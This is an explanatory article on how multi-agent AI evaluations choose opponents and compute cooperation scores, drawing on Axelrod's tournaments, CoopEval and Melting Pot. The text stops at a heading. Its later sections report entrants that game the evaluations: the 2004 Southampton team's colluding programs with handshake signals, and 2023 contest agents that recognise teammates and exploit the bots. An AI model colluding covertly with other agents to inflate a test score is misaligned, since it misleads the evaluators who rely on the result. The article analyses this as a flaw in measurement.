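# How multi-agent AI evaluations choose opponents and report cooperation scores

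## Why a cooperation score depends on the other players

A multi-agent evaluation is a test in which an artificial agent acts alongside other agents in a game or simulated situation and receives a score. Researchers run these tests to find out whether an agent cooperates, for example by leaving some of a shared resource for others or by giving up a small gain when that would leave everyone better off. The agent may be a program of a few lines or one that has learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In recent work it is often a large language model, which reads a description of the situation and writes its move.

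A cooperation score depends on what the other agents do as well as what the tested agent does. The same agent can therefore score differently with different players, unlike a pupil in an arithmetic exam, whose mark doesn't depend on who sits at the next desk.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the work on cooperation goes back to the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first tested the game in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two arrested accomplices who must each decide whether to confess.

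Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. The points that a player earns are its payoff. Two cooperators each get a reward R, and two defectors each get a punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, give the conventional values as 5, 3, 1 and 0:

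| Your move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | you 3, other 3 | you 0, other 5 |
| Defect | you 5, other 0 | you 1, other 1 |

A player scores 5 points for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating. Against a defector, the player scores 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting therefore scores more whatever the other player does, but if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. A social dilemma is any situation, with two or more players, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does.

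Repetition changes the problem, since a player who remembers earlier rounds can answer a defection with a defection. How much it changes depends, in theory, on whether the players know when the game ends. If both know that round ten is the last, both should defect in it, because no later round remains for punishment. Nothing done in round nine can then affect round ten, so they should defect in round nine too, and so on back to round one. If the end is open, for instance because every round has a fixed chance of being followed by another, this argument has no starting point. People mostly ignore the argument even when the length is known. The Stanford entry reports little difference between how they play long games of known length and open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds.

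The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

### Shared interest, mixed motives and pure conflict

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) sorts games by how closely the players' payoffs move together. In a game of pure common interest, anything that raises one player's payoff also raises the others'. An example is the card game Hanabi, in which the players work towards a common score. In a game of pure conflict, such as Go, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The prisoner's dilemma falls between these two extremes.

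Games that fall between pure common interest and pure conflict are called mixed-motive games. The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the term, used it to describe a player's relation to the other player, "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and ...", rather than players being unsure what they want (quoted in McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020, *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*). In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each would most like to be the only defector.

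### The steps of an evaluation

The focal agent is the agent being evaluated. Any other agent in the match is an opponent, or co-player, even if its interests do not conflict with the focal agent's. If the two share the same goal, "partner" is the more natural word.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the rules and surroundings of a test, called the substrate, from the agents in it. The agents that the organisers supply to interact with the agent being tested are the background population, and a substrate combined with a particular background population is a scenario. In the substrate Clean Up, players earn reward by picking berries in an orchard. The berries grow poorly when a nearby river gets too dirty, but players can't pick berries while they are away cleaning it. Clean Up with agents who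 clean the river diligently is one scenario, and Clean Up with agents who never leave the orchard is another. An agent that has learned to rely on others to clean may earn nothing in the second scenario. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same terms for language-model agents that negotiate in plain text.

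An evaluator has to choose the situations, the opponents and what to count, then run the matches and combine the counts into one score per agent. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. The opponents were the same six models, so each model was both scored and used as an opponent. They ran every possible match-up three times and told each model to maximise its own points. They then averaged each model's points over all its match-ups and reported the average on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

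Ranking the six models by cooperation rate, the share of an agent's decisions that are cooperative, would have produced quite a different order. In the plain one-shot games, GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, was the only model that still cooperated with any regularity, about half the time in three of the four dilemmas. It also had the lowest average payoff, at −0.13, which is less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. GPT-5.2 had the highest, at 0.14. Some measures also don't work in every game. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) points out that the total payoff of all players is useless as a measure in zero-sum games, where it is always zero.

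### Three strategies and ten rounds

A small example that can be checked by hand shows how much the choice of opponents can affect a score. Three programs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One always cooperates, one always defects, and one plays tit for tat. Each plays a ten-round match against every entrant, including a copy of itself.

Any two programs that never defect first cooperate in all ten rounds and earn 30 points each. Two always-defectors earn 10 each. Always-defect earns 50 points against always-cooperate, which earns 0. Against tit for tat, always-defect earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Tit for tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 9.

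| Points earned by | vs always-cooperate | vs always-defect | vs tit for tat | Mean, three entrants | Mean, second tit for tat added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 22.5 |
| Always-defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 24.7 | 22 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23 | 24.75 |

With three entrants, always-defect wins with a mean of 24.7 points. If a second copy of tit for tat enters, every program plays one more match, which repeats a result already in the table because the two copies behave identically. The means become 22.5 for always-cooperate, 22 for always-defect and 24.75 for tit for tat. Always-defect falls from first place to last, even though every agent behaves as before and every pairing has the same result.

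The effect remains when the score counts cooperation instead of points. Tit for tat cooperates in all ten rounds against always-cooperate and against its own copy, but in only one round against always-defect. Its cooperation rate is therefore 21 out of 30, or 70%. Adding another copy of tit for tat to the opponents raises the rate to 31 out of 40, or 77.5%. The program is the same in both cases, but a reader who saw only the percentages might think someone had improved it.

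If c, d and t are the shares of always-cooperate, always-defect and tit for tat among the entrants, the mean score is 50c + 10d + 14t for always-defect and 30c + 9d + 30t for tit for tat. Tit for tat therefore scores higher when 16t > 20c + d. With one entrant of each kind, always-defect is ahead because 16 is less than 21. Adding a second copy of tit for tat raises the left side to 32 and puts tit for tat ahead. Always-defect leads in the smaller field mostly because it can exploit the one always-cooperate entrant.

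Longer matches would not have put tit for tat ahead there. Over n rounds, always-defect collects 7n + 4 points from its three matches and tit for tat collects 7n − 1, so always-defect leads by five points whatever the match length. Leaving out each entry's match against a copy of itself does change the result. Always-defect then still leads after the second tit for tat joins, by 26 points per match to 23, and falls behind only when a third joins.

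The table's comparison of tit for tat with always-cooperate depends less on the population. Tit for tat's mean is higher by 9d, so it never scores lower in any mixture of these three strategies, and it scores higher whenever a defector is present. Changing the population can reorder some pairs of agents but not others, and an evaluator cannot tell which from a single column of means. Researchers have designed ranking methods that are unaffected by adding copies of an agent, and others in which agents' shares of the population shift over time towards the better scorers.

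The matches on the table's diagonal, where each program plays its own copy, are self-play. Matches between different agents, or between agents from separate training runs, are cross-play. For cooperative games, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the self-play score as the average of the diagonal entries and the cross-play score as the average of all the others. In self-play, always-cooperate and tit for tat tie at 30, and always-defect comes last with 10. In cross-play among the original three, always-defect leads with 32, followed by tit for tat with 19.5 and always-cooperate with 15. Tewolde and colleagues use "cross-play" more broadly, and their average over cross-play match-ups includes those in which a model meets itself.

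### Why mixed motives leave no fixed yardstick

The trouble is worst in games of mixed motives, because the extremes on either side of them each offer something fixed to measure against.

In two-player games of pure conflict, a player can guarantee a minimum average score whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. An evaluator can therefore measure how much an agent would lose to its best response, the strategy that earns the most against it. That figure does not depend on which agents entered the tournament.

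When all players have the same interests, the fixed point for comparison is the best result they could reach together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that optimal behaviour is easier to define in such games, so an evaluator can measure how far a team falls short of it. The score still depends heavily on the partner. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers and earn a point if their choices match. Two agents that train together can settle on a lever and earn the point every time. Two agents that trained separately have no way to tell which lever the other will choose, so they match one time in ten. The best possible score is 1 in both cases, so an average of 0.1 is clearly poor.

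Neither measure carries over well to the prisoner's dilemma. Always-defect is guaranteed at least 10 points in a ten-round match against any opponent, compared with 9 for tit for tat and 0 for always-cooperate. But ranking agents by that guarantee would reward a program that can never achieve mutual cooperation, which earns each player 30 points. The best joint result is 60 points per match, and both always-cooperate and tit for tat achieve it with themselves and with each other. However, the joint total doesn't show how the points were divided. When always-cooperate meets always-defect, the total is still 50, and always-defect gets all of it.

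Tewolde and colleagues write that in games like theirs, an agent's performance can only be measured relative to a population of agents. The Stanford entry explains why, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the other players all ignore what has happened so far, unconditional defection is the best policy, because defecting doesn't change how they play later. If they all start by cooperating but respond to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match, unconditional cooperation does better. Since no strategy can be best against both groups, none is best against every possible group of competitors.

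Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose computer tournaments made tit for tat famous, held from the start that a strategy's effectiveness depends on the strategies it competes against, as Rapoport and colleagues recount. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) describes much larger simulations that support his view. They covered more than 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments, and strategies that had excelled under Axelrod's conditions often failed against a wider variety of opponents.

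So choosing the entrants also means assuming whom the agent will meet. CoopEval, for example, uses an unweighted average over six language models, which is the right summary for a world where those six are equally common and nobody uses anything else.

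## Tournaments in which the entrants play one another

In a round robin, every entrant plays every other entrant. The organiser writes the rules, but the opponents are whoever enters. This takes little effort, and nobody can accuse the organiser of picking opponents that suit a favourite. The drawback is that the entrants together determine how hard the test is, usually without knowing who else has entered.

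### Axelrod's two tournaments

The best-known round robins date from around 1980. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes inviting professional game theorists to write programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen entries from five disciplines and added a fifteenth program, RANDOM, which cooperates half the time. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself. Each match lasted exactly 200 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that cooperated throughout earned 600 points each. Axelrod ran the round robin five times and ranked the programs by their average points per match against all fifteen opponents, including the copy.

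Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program and won with an average of 504. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that never defects first, except possibly in the last two rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. Because eight of the fifteen programs were nice, each of those eight scored about 600 points in more than half its matches.

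Axelrod then circulated a detailed analysis and invited entries for a second tournament. He received 62 programs from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists who had seen announcements in magazines. He hid the length of the matches so that no program could plan for a known last round. Every pair played five games of 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds, lengths drawn at random beforehand. Anyone could have entered tit for tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. It averaged 434.7 points per game; unbroken cooperation would have averaged 453. The runner-up, by Danny Champion, averaged 433.9.

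Tit for two tats defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it to the first contestants as a sample entry, and he later calculated that it would have won with an average of 532 if anyone had submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th. By then other entrants had also read the analysis and had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One of these, Tester, defects in the first round and, if the opponent doesn't retaliate, soon starts defecting every other round. It never defects twice in a row against tit for two tats, so tit for two tats never retaliates.

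### The tenth-placed program that settled the first ranking

The nice programs scored almost the same against one another, so their order depended on how they did against the rest. Axelrod found that two low-ranked "kingmakers" largely decided that order. The more important was Downing, which estimated whether its opponent was responding to its moves and defected if the opponent seemed unresponsive. Downing assumed at the start that its opponent was unresponsive, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat's replies led Downing to calculate that cooperating would score more, and tit for tat scored 597 points in the match. Most of the other nice programs fell into long runs of mutual defection with Downing. Morton Davis's program, which finished eighth in the tournament, scored only 194 against it.

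Davis's program finished 33 points per match behind tit for tat, and the match with Downing accounts for 27 of them. If Downing is removed from the published score table and all other results stay the same, Rudy Nydegger's program, which finished third in the actual tournament, wins with an average of 509 to tit for tat's 498.

Axelrod checked how far the second tournament's result depended on which programs were entered. A program's scores against just five of the entries explained 96% of the variation in average scores across the whole tournament. He treated each of the five as representing a group of similar opponents, counted the unexplained remainder as a sixth group, and recalculated the ranking six times, making each group in turn five times as large. Tit for tat won five of the recalculated tournaments and came second in the other, which was won by a program that had finished 49th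 in the actual tournament. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on the exact mix of entries, but the check only reweighted strategies that people had submitted, so it cannot cover kinds of opponent that nobody thought of.

### The same matches under other rules

Rapoport and colleagues kept the first tournament's match results and changed what the organiser did with them. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent the top scorer of each group to a final. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, 42% of the time, but won only 11% of the tournaments. A program by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%, and one by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport won 25%. (Amnon Rapoport is also the first author of the reanalysis.)

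The margins behind those percentages are tiny. In one example that Rapoport and colleagues describe, a single point separated the three finalists. The two programs that won most often each beat tit for tat by 600 points to 595, the score that defecting in rounds 199 and 200 would produce. Once the final has removed the aggressive programs, defecting at the end of the match is enough to win. This works only if the programs know which round is last, and in Axelrod's second tournament they didn't. The reanalysis shows that the format can change the winner, but it is weaker evidence about which program copes best with a repeated dilemma.

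Changing the scoring rule had a larger effect. Tit for tat defects only after its opponent has defected, so it can draw a match or lose it narrowly but can never win one. Rapoport and colleagues ranked the fifteen programs by matches won, as in most sports, and tit for tat came last with none. The ranking by wins was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by points (−0.10). In a 2004 tournament of 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45.

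However, counting wins is a questionable way to score a social dilemma, because it turns every match into a game of pure conflict, which a program that always defects can never lose. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament of 176 strategies in which the program that always defects outscored its opponent in about 162 of 175 matches on average. None of the fifteen strategies with the most points was among the fifteen with the most wins.

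Rapoport and colleagues also suspect that tit for tat would lose its lead if the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone were far more extreme, but they did not run that tournament. They point to simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

### Rerunning the second tournament

Axelrod's second tournament is the only well-known one whose full original source code is available, according to *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), which introduced a public library of strategies. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran programs running on modern machines and played the tournament 25,000 times, using the same five game lengths. Some of the programs choose moves at random, so the results vary from run to run.

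Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in 1980, won 31%, and seven other programs won the rest. Axelrod's published ranking was therefore one of many possible outcomes, and tit for tat was the most likely winner but far from certain to win. Most programs finished within three places of their original rank. Champion's program fell from second to twelfth after Knight and colleagues fixed a bug that let a count of the opponent's cooperative moves carry over from one match to the next. They couldn't tell whether the bug had affected the original result.

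They then added strategies from the public library, which held 209 that had not taken part. They worked out the winner for every way of adding one, two, three or four of them, almost 79 million tournaments in all. Tit for tat won 85% of the fields with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. These are shares of possible fields, so they aren't directly comparable with the 63%, which is a share of reruns of one field. Tit for tat usually still wins when a few newcomers join and the 63 original strategies remain the large majority.

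But when all 209 joined at once, the best of the original programs was Borufsen's, in 16th place, and tit for tat finished lower still. Knight and colleagues conclude that the original field was especially favourable to tit for tat. The second-round contestants knew that it had won the first, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. A round robin held after a well-publicised winner therefore partly tests how well each entry cooperates with that winner. Across the reruns, 75% of all moves were cooperative.

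Mistakes also hurt tit for tat. If two copies are cooperating and one move flips by accident, they start taking turns defecting, each answering the other's last defection. Their average falls from 3 points per round to 2.5, and a second accident can leave both defecting every time, for 1 point each. Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random in the original field. The cooperation rate fell to 65%, several middling entries rose to the top, and tit for tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which was tenth. Borufsen had included a way to break out of alternating defections. The comparison is a little unfair to the other contestants, who might have done the same if the rules had mentioned noise.

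### Strategies trained for a known field

Axelrod's contestants had to guess which strategies they would meet. Harper and colleagues trained strategies against known opponents, the more than 170 in the public library. Most of the training used an evolutionary algorithm, which started with 40 candidate strategies, played them against the library, kept the best ten, made altered copies of them and repeated this for up to 500 generations.

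In the tournament that followed, with 200-round matches and 50,000 repetitions, trained strategies took the top eleven places, and tit for tat never won. The top strategy was a 64-entry table with a move for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. The trained strategies were still generally nice, meaning they didn't defect first, but they learned to exploit weak opponents. Strategies that took the opening moves into account did better than those that ignored them. One likely reason is that in a fixed library, an opponent's opening moves help identify which program it is.

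The strategies had trained against much of the field they later faced, and Harper and colleagues note that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. There is some evidence that the advantage carries over to new opponents. The same table still came first when Knight and colleagues added the 63 Fortran programs to the library, although the library already held rewritten versions of some of them. Other rankings changed more. For example, a noise-tolerant variant called Omega tit for tat rose from 12th to third.

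### Entrants that play as a team

The contests so far assume that each program plays for itself. The 2004 tournament, held to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's, let people submit more than one program. A team at the University of Southampton (2004) announced that it had won with agents that "collude, rather than compete with each other". According to the news report *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, 60 of the 223 entries came from this team. Each opened with a known series of five to ten moves so that the programs could recognise one another. One program then cooperated while its partner defected, sacrificing its own score so that its partner could win.

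A rough calculation shows how much this can raise the leader's score. Suppose matches last 200 rounds, recognition takes ten of them, and one leader has 59 helpers. In each of the remaining 190 rounds, the leader earns 5 points instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, a gain of 380 points per helper. Averaged over 223 opponents, that adds about 100 points per match. In Axelrod's first tournament, only 33 points separated first place from eighth.

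The organisers had added noise, so an accidentally flipped move could spoil the signal. *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2006) describes how the team protected the signal with the redundant codes that engineers use to send messages over unreliable lines.

The team broke no rule of the game, but its result is weak evidence of how any one program would treat an unfamiliar opponent. The usual measures of cooperation would not reveal the problem either. A helper that gives in every round has a cooperation rate close to 100%, while the pair earns a combined 5 points per round instead of the 6 available from mutual cooperation. Limiting entries per team makes the scheme less effective, though separate teams could still agree on a signal.

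Strategies can also come to recognize each other without collusion between entrants. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) simulated populations for every pair among 164 strategies, with higher scorers copied more often. Success in such populations depends partly on how a strategy treats its own copies. When Harper and colleagues trained strategies to take over these populations, two of the strategies developed their own handshakes.

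### Counting the line-ups

A line-up is a choice of agent for each seat in a match. If a game has k seats and any of n agents can fill each one, with the same agent allowed in more than one seat, there are nᵏ possible line-ups. With 63 programs and two seats, this gives 3,969, the number of pairings Axelrod reports for his second tournament.

If the seats are interchangeable, A against B is the same match as B against A, and the number of possible line-ups falls to C(n+k−1, k). This is because each line-up can be written as a row of k dots and n−1 bars, where dots before the first bar are copies of the first agent, dots between the first and second bars are copies of the second, and so on. The row has n+k−1 places, and choosing which k of them hold dots determines the line-up.

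| Agents (n) | Seats (k) | Seats differ: nᵏ | Seats interchangeable: C(n+k−1, k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 36 | 21 |
| 6 | 3 | 216 | 56 |
| 20 | 3 | 8,000 | 1,540 |
| 20 | 7 | 1.28 billion | 657,800 |
| 63 | 2 | 3,969 | 2,016 |
| 63 | 7 | 3.9 trillion | 1.08 billion |

The six language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested can form 21 line-ups in the prisoner's dilemma and 56 in the three-player public goods game. The trust game has 36 because its two roles differ, with one player deciding whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. These numbers are manageable, but with 20 agents and seven interchangeable seats, playing every line-up once in consecutive one-minute matches would take about 15 months.

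When a game has more than two seats, an evaluator who runs every combination of agents must still choose how to weight them. In a three-player game with six agents, the focal agent has 36 ordered pairs of co-players, and in 6 of them (17%) the two co-players are copies of the same agent. If order is ignored, there are 21 pairs, and the same 6 make up 29%. Averaging over the unordered pairs gives identical co-players more weight than random seating would, which can favour an agent that does well only when its co-players are identical.

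### Choosing which matches to run

When there are too many line-ups to run, the evaluator has to leave some out, most simply by drawing matches at random. This favours nobody on average, but it can be very uneven in a single tournament. If each program in Axelrod's first tournament had met only five of its fifteen opponents, it would have had a one-in-three chance of drawing Downing. For Davis's program, that draw would have lowered its expected average by about 60 points, almost twice the gap between first and eighth place.

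Giving every program the same five opponents removes that unfairness, but the result still depends on which five are drawn. Two draws in three would leave out Downing, and without Downing, Nydegger's program has the highest average. Axelrod's five representative opponents were a much better sample, but he could identify them only after playing the full tournament. Even that sample would have been too imprecise to pick a winner, because predictions based on it missed by up to 24 points and less than one point separated first place from second.

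Researchers who breed strategies or designs by simulated evolution must also choose partners for testing each candidate. Preen and Bull (2014), in *Design Mining Interacting Wind Turbines*, list the usual options, which range from all possible partners to a subset or only the current best. Several of the studies they review got better results by adding a second partner, often a random one, when the parts of a problem interacted strongly. One study also found it best to credit each candidate with its highest score from several partners. Using the highest score makes sense when searching for a good combination, but in an evaluation it would overstate how well the agent does with an ordinary partner.

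A knockout bracket finds a winner among 64 entrants in 63 matches, compared with 2,016 for a round robin without self-matches. Organisers often seed the bracket, using earlier results to keep the strongest entrants apart until late, but this carries over any bias in those results. An agent eliminated in the first round has also been judged on only one opponent. A worse problem for social dilemmas is that each match must have a winner, so the bracket rewards outscoring the opponent. Tit for tat could advance only on tie-breaks, while a program that always defects would never lose on points. Rapoport and colleagues avoided this by deciding each group on total points.

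The evaluator can also choose each match based on the results so far, for example by pairing agents with similar scores until their order is clear. This works well when matches between close rivals are informative. They were not in Axelrod's first tournament, where the top eight programs' totals against one another, each including its self-match, ranged from 4,789 to 4,794 points. A scheme that kept pairing the leaders would have produced near-ties and seldom included Downing, the program whose matches did most to separate them. Adaptive schemes can also leave an agent's score too low if it does poorly in its first few matches by chance and the evaluator then stops testing it, whereas an agent with a lucky start gets more matches in which its average can fall back.

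## Testing against opponents built by the organisers

Organisers can supply the opponents themselves so that the difficulty of the test doesn't depend on the entrants. Every agent, even one submitted years later, then faces the same opponents. Melting Pot, a test suite that DeepMind released in 2021 for reinforcement learning agents, works this way.

### Train on the substrate, test among strangers

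In Melting Pot, developers may train their agents on a substrate by any method and for as long as they like, but they may not train them on the test scenarios. In a scenario, some of the players are "bots", Melting Pot's name for members of the background population. The agents don't learn during the test, so a scenario measures how well they cope with unfamiliar players on a substrate they already know.

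Leibo and colleagues took the idea from image recognition, where researchers score a program on pictures it has never seen. Building such a test set for games takes a lot of work, because making each new test environment is like writing a new computer game. But the other players are part of an agent's environment, so replacing them creates a new test within the same game. The first release of *Melting Pot* made about 85 scenarios from 21 substrates, and *Melting Pot 2.0* has more than 250 scenarios on more than 50.

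The first release also showed that testing agents only with their training partners can miss weaknesses. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward and "prosocial" variants on the average reward of the whole group. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player also cooperates, two of the prosocial variants did about as well as their selfish counterparts among the agents they had trained with. Among the bots, their scores fell much closer to those of random play because they had learned only how to cooperate and defectors exploited them.

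### How the organisers make a bot

A designer starts from a description of a behaviour, such as cleaning in Clean Up only when others are cleaning, and looks for a reward that will produce it. This is easier than the task the tested agents face, because the designer can reward any event in the substrate, such as eating an apple or "zapping" another player with a beam, while the tested agents learn from what they see on the screen and the points they earn.

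Sometimes no single reward produces the behaviour the designers want, so they build what they call a puppet. They train one neural network to pursue several simple goals on command, switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the network for following the current one. During the test, a short hand-written script issues the commands, using rules of the form "if this event happens, switch to that behaviour".

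Other bots are ordinary learners. In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-growing game, the designers trained a range of agents and picked those that planted the most green berries. The aggressive bots in the Territory games learned to fight while training among players who got a reward for zapping, though they had no special reward for aggression themselves.

The bots also have to handle agents that nobody has built yet, so the designers include some agents in the training group that learn from the substrate's normal reward and are likely to resemble the agents under test. Finally, they run 10 to 30 episodes (complete plays of the game) in which each candidate meets familiar and unfamiliar bots, and they reject candidates that don't behave as specified. This check shows that a bot behaves as described among other bots, but it is weaker evidence of how the bot will behave with a contestant's agent,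 which may do things that no bot has done.

### Resident and visitor mode

A scenario also sets how many players are focal agents and how many are bots. In resident mode the focal agents outnumber the bots, and in visitor mode they are outnumbered. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both modes with the example of a self-driving car company, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

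Resident mode tests whether the focal agents keep cooperating when a few outsiders are present. One Clean Up scenario tests whether four focal agents keep cleaning the river when they share the orchard with three bots that eat apples and never clean.

Visitor mode tests whether a focal agent can work out how the bots around it behave and adapt to them. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant berries of three colours, and each colour ripens faster the more of the field it fills. In one scenario, four focal agents that earn double for red berries join twelve bots that plant green. The focal agents are too few to turn the field red, so they have to accept a green one.

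The evaluator draws each focal agent independently from the population that the developers submit. Developers therefore can't count on getting one agent trained to clean and another trained to eat, so any division of labour has to arise during the match. Leibo and colleagues also describe a "universalization" mode, which has no bots and puts the same policy in every seat. In a substrate about running chemical reactions, one type of agent did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly in this mode, because some agents of that type had learned to rely on others to do part of the work.

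### The per-capita focal return

The main score is the average payoff of the focal agents. For a match with N players, m of them focal, it is

R̄ = (1/m) × Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

where the sum runs over all N players. Rᵢ is the total reward of player i in an episode, E[Rᵢ] is its expected value over the possible draws of agents and the chance events in the game, and cᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a bot.

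If four focal agents in Clean Up earn 20, 20, 10 and 10 points while three bots earn 40 each, the per-capita focal return is 60/4 = 15. It would still be 15 if the bots had earned nothing, or if one focal agent had earned all 60 points.

Some substrates pay out far more points than others, so the organisers rescale each result:

score = (return − worst reference return) / (best reference return − worst reference return)

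The score of a reference agent that moves at random usually sets the bottom of the scale. The top is usually the score of an "exploiter", an agent that trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own reward.

A selfish learner sets the top of the scale low in games where success requires cooperation. In the Clean Up scenario with three bots that never clean, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. Random play can also set the bottom of the scale misleadingly low. In the two-player game Coins, collecting a coin of the partner's colour earns 1 point and takes 2 from the partner. Random play scores so far below zero in this game that every trained agent gets a high rescaled score, although *Melting Pot 2.0* reports that none of them had learned to cooperate.

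### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition under this protocol, which attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. Each entry had to cover four substrates. Clean Up has seven players and Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and when two of them interact, the tokens they carry determine their payoffs. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward from walls they have painted in their own colour. Two hits from a zapping beam remove a player for the rest of the episode or destroy a wall permanently.

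The organisers published 22 scenarios, with the code and a description of the bots. Nine were for Clean Up, six for the prisoner's dilemma, four for Territory and three for Allelopathic Harvest. The organisers held back another 51, which came from the same general classes but varied in features such as the number of focal agents and the mixture of bots.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per submission | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
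|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | all 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

During the ten-day practice phase, teams saw their scores on the 12 held-out scenarios and could revise their agents. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the organisers counted the best one. The teams never saw the code of the held-out bots, but they had already seen their scores on nearly a quarter of the final scenarios.

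The organisers averaged the final scores over scenarios and substrates, on a scale where 1 is the score of the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0*. Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1, improving on the published methods, and the ranking stayed the same under a trimmed mean. It is harder to tell from these scores how well the entries cooperated, because the baselines were weak in several social dilemmas and the scores cover only the focal agents.

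### How the winners told their own agents from the bots

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training its agents. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules in detail. The contest provided no channel for messages between agents, but players could see one another move. If a team submitted a single policy, the evaluator copied it into every focal seat, so any unusual opening that the policy prescribed would identify a fellow focal agent.

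In Territory: Rooms, each of the team's agents began by turning and firing its painting beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour didn't do the same, the agent treated it as a bot. Agents that first saw each other later in the episode fired the painting beam as a greeting. A player that fired it more than eight times had to be a bot, since each of the team's agents had at most eight other players to greet.

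The focal agents then painted walls that were unclaimed or belonged to bots. From step 70, they broke through walls to reach more they could paint. They also hunted any bots they could reach, staying out of the bots' firing range and taking advantage of the delay after each shot.

In Clean Up, the agents first walked to the west wall and lined up side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others picked apples for the rest of the episode. A cleaner went to pick apples once it had seen no dirt for 20 steps or had seen enough other players in the river, and it returned when the apples ran out. *Melting Pot 2.0* reports that apples grow fastest when two players clean at once, so this division of labour is sensible. These rules also meant that the focal agents stopped cleaning when enough bots were doing it for them.

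The prisoner's dilemma rules had no signal. The agents took "cooperate" tokens only if they could see no "defect" tokens. They then interacted with the nearest available player, even if that player was on their own side.

The team monkey_king also wrote rules by hand, and its Clean Up agents met at the river, counted their teammates at step 30 and shared out the jobs. The team rookie trained neural networks but gave them a hand-written opening for Territory, in which they painted walls in four directions to show who they were. In Allelopathic Harvest, rookie wanted its agents to turn blue, an unpopular colour, but it had mixed up the codes for red and blue and did poorly. MeltingTeam thought the ideal prisoner's dilemma agent would cooperate with its own side and defect against the bots. The team couldn't tell the two apart from the images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

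The Southampton team used the same kind of signal in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament, but it had to enter 60 programs to make the scheme work. In the Melting Pot contest, one submission was enough because the organisers filled all the focal seats from it.

### What happened to the bots

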